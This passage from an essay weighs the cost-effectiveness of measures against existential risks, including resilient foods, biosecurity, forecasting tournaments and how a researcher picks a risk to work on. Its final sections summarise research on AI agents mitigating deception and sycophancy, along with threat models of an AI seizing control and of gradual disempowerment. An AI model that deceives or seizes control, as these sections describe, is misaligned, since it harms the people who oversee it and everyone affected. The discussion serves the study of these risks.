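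The familiar dispute over how much future generations count may matter less here than people expect. The economic model in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* gives them no weight in its basic case for prevention, yet in most of its scenarios the best policy is to spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, which is roughly $300 billion a year for the United States. Somebody who cares only about people alive today can therefore still have good reason to support a large increase in targeted work on AI.

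## What cost-effectiveness studies have found

Only a few studies quantify the choice between direct and cross-cutting measures. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues came closest to comparing the two head-to-head in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022). They asked whether an extra dollar would do more for humanity's long-term future if spent on AI safety or on resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight. They concluded that resilient foods were very probably the better choice.

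### Resilient foods and AI safety

They used a Monte Carlo model, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. David Denkenberger chose the inputs for one of the two versions, partly from a survey, and Anders Sandberg chose them for the other. The table gives the average inputs for the food side.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
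|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years for which the plans stay useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the plans would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a sudden 10% fall in world food production | 3% | 0.9% |
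| Share of long-term potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the plans would prevent | 30% | 30% |

The benefit for each disaster is its yearly probability multiplied by the loss it would cause, the share of that loss prevented, and the number of years. Denkenberger and colleagues also subtract a little for moral hazard, since governments might keep larger arsenals if they knew people could still eat after a nuclear war.

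The losses and the shares prevented in the survey version come from a questionnaire that the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) sent to 32 researchers, eight of whom replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, which works on resilient foods, and two had co-written the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biased the answers in favour of resilient foods.

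Some of the answers are hard to believe. If nuclear war stayed as likely as in the survey version for a century, it would destroy about 19% of humanity's potential on average, which is more than Ord's estimate of total existential risk. The figure for food shortfalls is even less believable. The questionnaire's example was an eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, and the average answer was that such an event would destroy 13% of humanity's long-term potential, though humanity seems to have recovered completely from 1816. Sandberg's figure of 0.03% is over 400 times lower and much more plausible.

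The AI side is the same in both versions. Denkenberger and colleagues adapted it from an unpublished model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, with parts by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. On average, the model assumes a risk of about 5% from AI over the next hundred years and a field of 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive. It also assumes that doubling the field's work would prevent 3% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. At $6 million per career, the 500 researchers cost $3 billion, and the comparison is with AI safety funding beyond that amount.

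| Money for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 400 times as good as AI safety (98% confidence that it is better) | 100 times (99%) |
| Average over the first $100 million | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

The next dollar was so much more cost-effective than the 100 millionth because less than $1 million had gone directly into preparing resilient foods for a catastrophe.

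The ratios are rough, even if one accepts every input. Multiplying the average inputs of the survey version gives a ratio above 100 for the first $100 million, rather than 20. *Cost-effectiveness of foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, 2018) found that better-behaved probability distributions doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of AI safety in an earlier version of the model. The confidence figures are probably more reliable than the ratios, but they account only for uncertainty within the model. Denkenberger and colleagues say that doubts about the model itself should considerably reduce overall confidence.

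### The AI inputs since 2022

The paper used GPT-3 as its example of AI becoming more general and estimated AI safety spending at about $10 million a year. That was probably too low even when the paper came out, since *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. By 2025, a single donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was giving roughly $30 million a year to AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025).

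The model already assumes that AI safety will receive $3 billion, which limits how much this growth affects the comparison. Other changes matter more. If the field eventually has 5,000 researchers instead of 500, each additional one does about a tenth as much good, which favours resilient foods. If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord thinks, AI safety is worth about twice as much as in the model. And if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, plans for resilient foods will have less time to be useful, because the AI will either destroy humanity or provide better ways of surviving a famine.

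### Changing one input tenfold

Denkenberger and colleagues tested how pessimistic their assumptions about resilient foods had to be before AI safety became more cost-effective than the next dollar spent on those foods. They had to set three inputs to pessimistic values at once in the survey version of the model, and five in Sandberg's version. But they did not vary the inputs for AI safety. The most uncertain of these is the share of AI catastrophes that doubling the work on AI safety would prevent. Their range for that share is 0.1% to 10%.

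The next table changes one input at a time. A number above 1 means that resilient foods do better.

| Change | Next dollar, survey | 100 millionth dollar, survey | Next dollar, Sandberg | 100 millionth dollar, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 6 | 100 | 4 |
| Doubling AI safety work prevents 30% of AI catastrophes, not 3% | 40 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.4 |
| A food shortfall does a tenth of the lasting damage | about 220 | about 3 | 100 | 4 |
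| A nuclear war does a tenth of the lasting damage | about 220 | about 3 | about 10 | about 0.4 |
| Food plans stay useful for only 5 years | 100 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.3 |

Resilient foods remain the better use of the next dollar under each of these changes alone, but often not of the full $100 million. The 30% figure is well outside the model's range, and at 10% resilient foods would still be slightly ahead. Combining several changes could reverse even the result for the next dollar. In Sandberg's version, the ratio would fall from 100 to about 0.7 if AI safety were ten times as effective and the food plans were limited to five years.

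The result that holds up best is therefore only that a first few million dollars for a nearly unfunded field looked like a good use of money in 2022. This was at least as much because the field had so little money as because it was cross-cutting.

### Better health systems

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) asked whether preventing human extinction from disease is a sensible use of biosecurity money. Their example is the $250 billion programme whose cost per life-year Thorstad later recalculated. It would spend the money over a century to bring health systems worldwide up to minimum international standards.

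They estimated the risk itself in three ways:

- At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100.
- A risk assessment of American research on dangerous pathogens implied a 0.016% to 0.8% yearly chance of a pandemic, after adjustments for deliberate misuse and for laboratories in other countries. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end in existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".
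- In past terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons, each tenfold rise in deaths made an attack about three times rarer. Extending that pattern to attacks that kill five billion people, and a similar pattern for wars, gives a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 500,000.

The table shows what the programme would cost under each estimate. The middle column counts only the seven billion people alive in 2017. The last column assumes humanity would otherwise continue for a million years, with ten billion people alive at a time.

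| Source of the risk estimate | Cost per life saved, present people only | Cost per year of life, future people included |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $180,000 | $0.13 |
| Pattern of past attacks and wars | $19 million | $13 |
| Pathogen research | $45 million to $2.2 billion | $31 to $1,600 |

The highest risk estimate is 12,500 times the lowest, and the cost varies by the same factor. The programme looks reasonable on nearly all the estimates if future people count, but otherwise preventing extinction justifies it only on the survey's figure. Better health systems would also save many people from ordinary diseases, though. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider their historical methods conservative because those methods leave out the possibility that new technology will make biological weapons much easier to build.

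### An ordinary government test

Governments already compare the cost of safety measures with the value of the lives they save. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that this test justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war, which they assume would kill that many. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if it is constant. They calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

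A programme that lowered the risk for the decade from 1.85% to 1.75% would prevent about 190,000 American deaths on average. American agencies will typically pay around $10 million to prevent one death, so the programme would be worth up to $1.9 trillion to the United States alone. If the true risk were a twentieth as large, the same proportional cut would still be worth about $95 billion.

The measures Shulman and Thornley have in mind include direct measures against pandemics, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories and better ways of tracing an engineered pathogen to its source. Refuges, which are cross-cutting, do badly on the same test because they would save few people now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the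 sake of future generations.

The weak point is the estimated size of the reduction, since nobody knows whether a given list of measures would lower the risk by a tenth or a thousandth of a percentage point. The cost-benefit test is still useful because a very small reduction is enough to pass it. At $10 million per American life, a $1 million project passes if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 1.9 billion.

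*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* estimates the benefit of halving all human-made risks together between 2026 and 2125. The benefit is substantial across a wide range of risk levels. Its monetary value rises with economic growth and falls if people discount the future more heavily. The estimate describes an ideal cross-cutting measure rather than a specific project that a funder could support.

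### Rethink Priorities' model

The research group Rethink Priorities built a tool for comparing charitable causes in 2023. In May 2026 it launched a new model and a fund that follows the model's recommendations. The new model covers global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. It scores each fund by multiplying the fund's expected effects in each future period by the weight a donor gives that period. Preventing extinction scores extremely high because it can preserve around 10³² years of human life that would be lived more than 500 years from now.

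Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much the results depend on the donor's attitude to risk. The second column of the table below gives the ordinary expected value. In the third, the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes get less weight the better they are, down to zero for the very best.

| Fund | Expected value (in units of 10³⁰) | With the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
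| Biosecurity | 11.2 | −0.5 |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 11.1 | −0.5 |
| AI safety | 1.1 | −27.1 |

All three scores become negative. The score for GiveWell, which funds health programmes in poor countries, barely changes. The AI fund's expected value is a small difference between very large possible benefits and very large possible harms, and by these figures it would fall to zero if the discounted benefits were about 4% smaller. Rethink Priorities (2023) reported a similar pattern in its earlier tool, where much of a project's expected value often came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs.

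On this model, a donor with $100 million who wants the highest expected value would give $60 million to biosecurity, $40 million to nuclear policy and nothing to AI safety. This is surprising because many researchers think AI is the largest risk. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that small changes in how one divides extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war can shift large parts of the budget. The model also discounts everything except AI safety by 40% to allow for the effects of AI, a figure that came from informal conversations with several people. In a discussion of the launch, Rethink Priorities staff said that raising the discount to 90% would move little more money to AI safety.

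The model cannot show whether direct or cross-cutting work is more cost-effective. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* lists indirect effects among the model's omissions, and most of the benefits of a cross-cutting measure such as better diplomacy are indirect.

### The results side by side

The table converts the results into the same units where possible. For resilient foods, "existential risk" means the average share of humanity's potential that the money would save.

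| Measure | Fall in existential risk per $1 million | Cost per life saved, present people only | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, survey version | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 500 | $0.20 to $400 (10% shortfalls only) | Lasting damage from a food shortfall |
| Resilient foods, Sandberg's version | 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 1,250 | no separate estimate | Chance of nuclear war |
| AI safety, after $3 billion | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100,000 | $16 to $12,000 | Effect of additional work |
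| Better health systems | 1 in 16 trillion to 1 in 1.25 billion | $180,000 to $2.2 billion | Risk of extinction from disease |
| American catastrophe programme | worthwhile above 1 in 1.9 billion (risk of global catastrophe) | worthwhile below $10 million per American | Effect of the programme |
| Biosecurity, nuclear and AI funds | scores of about 10 to 10 to 1 | no comparable figure | Weight given to the best outcomes |

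These estimates are not a reliable ranking of the measures. Resilient foods appear thousands of times more cost-effective than health systems largely because the researchers who studied them made more optimistic assumptions. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that spending about $80 million on resilient foods would prevent 30% of a loss, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending $250 billion on health systems would prevent 1% of a risk. Per dollar, the first assumption is nearly 100,000 times as optimistic as the second, and neither is based on measurement.

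The models are more useful for identifying which disagreements matter. For example, a twofold difference in the cost of a resilient-food programme changes the results little, so disagreement about how much lasting damage a nuclear war would do matters more. Some of the inputs can also be improved. Denkenberger and colleagues recommend questioning experts more carefully and running pilot projects to establish what resilient foods would cost. Researchers could measure how much food a pilot factory makes and how quickly, but they would still have to estimate how that food would affect the chance of an existential catastrophe.

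## How a researcher chooses which risk to work on

A model like the one by Denkenberger and colleagues takes months to build, so a researcher deciding what to do after a doctorate can't build one for every risk. Many people in effective altruism start with a rougher comparison of problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness.

### Three ratios

Each quantity is a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
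- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra researcher

Multiplying the three together cancels the shares and percentages and leaves the good done per extra researcher. For an existential risk, importance is the size of the risk, since solving the whole problem would remove all of it.

The table compares two risks. The probabilities are Ord's and the other inputs are invented.

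| | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 10% | 3.3% |
| Share solved by doubling the number of researchers | 2% | 5% |
| Researchers now | 1,000 | 300 |
| Increase from one more researcher | 0.1% | 0.33% |
| Risk removed by one more researcher | 2 in a million | 5.6 in a million |

AI risk is three times as important as pandemic risk, but pandemic risk is 2.5 times as tractable and 3.3 times as neglected, so an extra researcher does 2.8 times as much good working on pandemics as on AI.

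The units cancel only if tractability means the effect of a percentage increase in resources. Someone might call pandemic research tractable because one more biologist would make a big difference to such a small field. That judgement already includes neglectedness, so multiplying by neglectedness would count it twice.

### When nobody knows the tractability

Ord proposes that, when people have no idea which risks are more tractable, the world should divide its resources in proportion to how much each risk contributes to the total. On his figures, AI would get about 53%, engineered pandemics 18% and nuclear war 0.5%. Under this rule, an individual should help bring actual spending closer to that division.

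He credits the rule to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had studied how to allocate effort among problems of unknown difficulty. If a problem might need ten years of work or ten thousand, it is reasonable to assume that each doubling of effort has about the same chance of solving it. Returns are then logarithmic, as in the doubling model used earlier to compare broad and targeted funding. If x researchers work on a risk of size p, the benefit is proportional to p × log x, and one more researcher adds a benefit proportional to p/x. The total benefit is greatest when p/x is the same for every risk, which means the number of researchers working on each risk is proportional to its size.

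Dividing the table's 1,300 researchers proportionally would put 975 on AI and 325 on pandemics, close to the actual numbers. The next researcher should still choose pandemics, but p/x is only 11% higher for pandemics than for AI. Nearly all of the 2.8-fold advantage for pandemics came from the invented tractability figures.

The four red-teamers who criticised Ord's chapter in 2022 complained that he devotes a large part of his book to the probabilities and hardly any effort to tractability. They also found that the apparent original source of the proportional rule stated it only as a conjecture. The rule has a short derivation if returns are logarithmic, but it still lacks evidence that they are.

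The red-teamers' other objection, that people do know something about tractability, is stronger. Scientists understand biological risk fairly well, and most of the remaining obstacles are in engineering, regulation and politics, whereas nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. The red-teamers concluded that AI risk is probably less tractable on average. That may be true, but greater uncertainty doesn't by itself lower an average. If doubling the number of AI safety researchers is equally likely to solve 0.1% or 10% of the problem, the expected share solved is about 5%, the same as for pandemics in the table.

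### Soon, sudden and sharp

Ord would also give priority to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. A risk decades away leaves time for later, better-informed people to deal with it. A sudden catastrophe gives people little time to respond once it begins. A sharp risk is unlikely to produce a smaller disaster first as a warning.

These rules can conflict. The red-teamers saw no way to combine them and worried that people would give most weight to whichever rule supported what they already believed. Nuclear industry lobbyists, for example, could do this deliberately.

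Much of the conflict disappears if neglectedness is measured by all the work that people will do before the danger arrives. Suppose two risks are equally large and tractable, and each will receive 3,000 researcher-years at the present pace. One of them will probably cause a small disaster first, and that warning will lead people to do another 27,000 researcher-years of work. An extra year of work now adds 1/3,000 to the total for the risk without a warning but only 1/30,000 to the total for the risk with one, so the risk without a warning is ten times as neglected. Early work on the risk with a warning could still be valuable if it guided the people who joined later.

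The red-teamers themselves preferred to make society acceptably resilient before working on particular risks, partly because they doubted that anyone can estimate the probabilities. They did not specify what level of resilience would be acceptable.

### The forecasting tournament

The most thorough attempt to estimate existential risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that they debated 59 questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then superforecasters and experts discussed theirs in separate groups, and finally they joined mixed groups before giving their final numbers. Most spent dozens of hours on this. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay for accuracy, so on long-range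 questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert's final forecast was a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster's was 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

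Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters debated for four months without materially changing each other's views. The researchers suggest that participants may have looked mainly for evidence that supported their existing views, because a wrong forecast about the distant future wouldn't embarrass them soon. Some participants also blamed the format of written comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

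The experts were not a representative sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and people who go to these meetups often already think existential risk is high. Wording may also matter. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities or had already formed views.

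A researcher choosing between risks needs to know their relative size more than their absolute size, and the groups agreed more about relative size. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

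Forecasters agree much less about which risk comes second. Ord considers engineered pandemics 33 times as great a risk as nuclear war. The superforecasters' median estimates put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, about seven times the 0.01% for an engineered pathogen. Ord also counts unrecoverable collapse, but that hardly explains the difference, since collapse is what many people fear most from a nuclear war. Two of the best-known sets of estimates therefore support opposite choices between biosecurity and arms control.

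By 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. This is a reason to take the experts somewhat more seriously on AI. But accuracy across the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so track records don't yet show whose estimates to believe.

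### Newer estimates

In the Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys, experts' estimates of AI's share of the danger depend on the pace of AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts in May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert expects a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and attributes about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, those figures rise to 10% and 67%. Under the proportional rule, AI's share of the world's effort should be more than twice as large in the second case.

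Estimates from different surveys can look contradictory because the surveys define "catastrophe" differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years. Experts cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gave only a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030. But Saeri and colleagues counted any event with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and some hurricanes have cost more than that. Their figures can help a researcher choose among AI risks, but they aren't comparable with Ord's estimate for pandemics.

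Some of these studies also provide a little evidence about tractability. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no new safeguards were added. Five remained above 10% with practical safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters how various safeguards would change the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. Estimates of how much safeguards would reduce a risk are closer to what a researcher needs than another estimate of the total risk.

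AI systems may soon answer many more of them. The institute now publishes weekly risk forecasts made by a group of AI models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Estimating tractability requires a conditional forecast of how much the risk would fall if more people worked on it.

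The method behind an estimate can matter as much as who made it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for pandemics, for example, differed by a factor of 12,500 depending on the method. Beard, Rowe and Fox examined the available methods in 2020. According to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), they concluded that some methods are clearly better than others, but that researchers on existential risk often rely on the flawed ones. A researcher should therefore try figures from at least two methods and check whether their choice of risk stays the same.

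### What researchers study

Neglectedness seems easier to measure because one can count papers. Jehn and colleagues searched a large open catalogue for documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437. They grouped these by the number of shared references and found ten clusters relevant to the field. Annual output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

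AI has the most documents, closely followed by climate change, although Ord considers AI a hundred times as great a risk. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. The search missed relevant research that uses neither search phrase and included papers that mention one only in passing, so its results don't establish that nuclear war is neglected or climate change crowded. A better count would start with the people working on a particular problem, such as false alarms in missile-warning systems.

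The review found that the number of new documents on pandemics rose in 2020, while every other cluster shrank or stayed level. This fits the idea that a risk that gives a warning will attract help later. It also found that a small group of authors writes most of the work on food security and resilience, so one newcomer could noticeably enlarge that field.

### Who sets the priorities

Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of the publications in the review. About three quarters of the authors are men, including the ten most prolific.

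In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a narrow group like this will build its own values into its choice of risks. They trace the field's dominant approach to three uncommon beliefs: that humanity should develop into something posthuman, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that the far future should often decide what people do now. They point out that under Nick Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Few people would put that in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of researchers, public deliberation about policy, and a separation between the study of how catastrophes happen and the ethics of extinction.

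This criticism of the definitions is strong, but it does less to undermine the priority given to AI. The superforecasters had few ties to effective altruism and also gave AI the largest share of extra resources. Shulman and Thornley's argument for preventing catastrophes gives no weight to future generations. Members of the public could reasonably decide how bad a permanent dictatorship would be compared with extinction, but they can't establish by voting how likely an engineered pandemic is.

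A narrow group can still get facts wrong, particularly if its members have all read the same books and overlook the same hazards. Jehn and colleagues found that the field has broadened from mostly philosophical discussions to subjects such as food security, which should make shared oversights less likely. A researcher can also check how much a choice depends on unusual values by redoing the calculation with only the deaths of people alive today.

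### Skills and trial projects

The three ratios describe an average extra researcher. A particular person should multiply the result by how productive they expect to be in that field compared with the average. An experienced virologist who moves to machine learning may be less productive than average there for years, and that loss can easily outweigh a threefold difference between the risks.

People often don't know how well a new field would suit them, so finding out has a value of its own. Suppose a biologist's pandemic research is worth 6 units a year. Her AI safety research would be worth 10 units a year if she is good at it and nothing if she isn't, and the two are equally likely. The expected value of switching is therefore 5 units a year, so without more information she should stay in pandemic research and produce 120 units over 20 years.

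She could instead spend the first six months on a trial project in AI safety. If the trial were always right, she would expect 156 units over the remaining 19.5 years, even if the trial itself produced nothing. If it were right 75% of the time, she would expect about 132. If it were right only 60% of the time, even an encouraging result would leave AI safety worth no more than the 6 units a year she could already count on, so the trial would waste six months.

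The same reasoning applies to studying the risks. The red-teamers complained that Ord never compares the value of investigating risks with that of reducing them. Investigation is most useful when the leading options are close in value and a plausible finding could change which one the researcher chooses.

### Judging research in advance

A researcher who has chosen a risk must still choose a project, and experts often disagree about which projects are promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

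When two researchers compared the same pair of proposals, they initially preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimated human agreement on those pairs at 77%. A stricter comparison gave 83%, but covered only 50 of the pairs.

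The 77% therefore applies to clear cases, and someone choosing between two similar projects should expect much less agreement. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Agreement is low outside AI safety too. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* reports that human judges of other research proposals were 56% consistent, while reviewers assessing papers for two large machine learning conferences were 66% and 72% consistent.

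Experts who agree may also be wrong, since nobody knows which of the proposals would have lowered the risk from AI. If experts can't reliably agree on which project is better, their estimates of how much a whole field would achieve with twice as many people deserve little confidence. This supports Ord's fallback of proportional allocation. It also favours small pilot studies, which can show that a method fails before anyone has spent years on it.

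### Two researchers

Ines and Paul are invented researchers who both start from the inputs in the first table. Ines, a virologist, expects to be twice as productive as the average researcher in pandemic work and half as productive in AI safety. Paul, a machine learning engineer, expects to be four times as productive as the average in AI safety and half as productive in pandemic work.

| Risk removed, in millionths | AI | Engineered pandemics |
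|---|---|---|
| Average researcher | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Ines | 1.0 | 11.1 |
| Paul | 8.0 | 2.8 |

Ines should work on pandemics and Paul on AI. Paul's choice assumes that doubling the number of AI safety researchers would solve 2% of the problem, and it would change if the figure were below 0.7%. An estimate that low would be quite reasonable, so he has good reason to begin with a short project and to ask experienced researchers what the field could achieve with more people.

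Ines should check the probabilities first. With her skills, she should switch to AI safety only if AI is more than 33 times as great a risk as engineered pandemics. Ord thinks it is three times as great. By the superforecasters' estimates for extinction, it is 38 times as great, so AI safety would be a slightly better choice even for a virologist.

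## Direct and cross-cutting measures against AI risk

The same AI system can be a hazard in itself, a risk factor that makes other hazards worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen, and a tool for reducing those hazards. Ines and Paul's comparison of AI with pandemics treated the two as separate hazards, so it left out the last two roles.

By Ord's estimates, AI matters most as a hazard. He gives it a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and his estimates for the other risks add up to 9%. If AI were responsible for a tenth of that 9%, it would contribute 0.9 percentage points as a risk factor. AI tools that cut the 9% by a tenth would also remove 0.9 points. If the tools cut the risk from AI itself by a tenth as well, they would remove another 1 point, so more than half of their value would come from reducing AI risk.

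### Aligning, testing and limiting AI systems

The main direct measures are alignment research, dangerous-capability testing and limits on development. Testers check whether a system could do serious harm, so that its developer can add safeguards or delay its release. OpenAI rated one of its models, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for AI self-improvement for the first time, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post. A rating like this lowers risk only if it changes what the developer does.

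Limits on AI development give researchers more time. But *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) points out that controlling which systems people build gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also block beneficial uses.

AI systems have begun to do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents working on ten known failures, including deception, giving in to harmful requests and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, checked the test scores and tried again.

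The agents reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, and the agents' best methods did better than theirs on all seven failures the researchers had addressed. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so the agents can try far more ideas for the same money.

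The small models had only about two to seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so these results are weak evidence about the most powerful systems. Chen and colleagues also ran one early test on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 chose data to raise the score on that same audit, and nobody checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

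The method also needs a test for each failure. Some dangerous behaviour may be too rare to measure, or may appear only when a system works alone for days. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then release a misaligned system while believing they had aligned it, even if the research agents had never tried to deceive them.

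In November 2026, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, wrote to the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). If AI agents can easily reduce any failure that has a good test, human researchers should probably spend more of their time designing tests for failures that have none.

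### Accumulating risk

In the usual account of an AI catastrophe, one extremely capable system seizes control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and sets out an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis. On this view, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

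Harms that seem tolerable one at a time could together create an existential risk. Suppose a large blackout has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing permanent collapse in a healthy society, and each of five harms triples that chance. With one harm, the chance is still only about 1 in 33,000. With all five, it is 243 times the original (3⁵), or about 1 in 410. Removing any one harm would then cut the risk by two thirds, so a funder could begin with whichever is cheapest to fix.

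The scenario's last step is its weakest. Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as Covid showed. Covid is evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but not that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations and monitoring to find the thresholds. Until somebody does this work, the hypothesis gives good reasons to study how AI's harms interact, but no basis for quantifying the risk.

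### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of the future without any collapse. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century.

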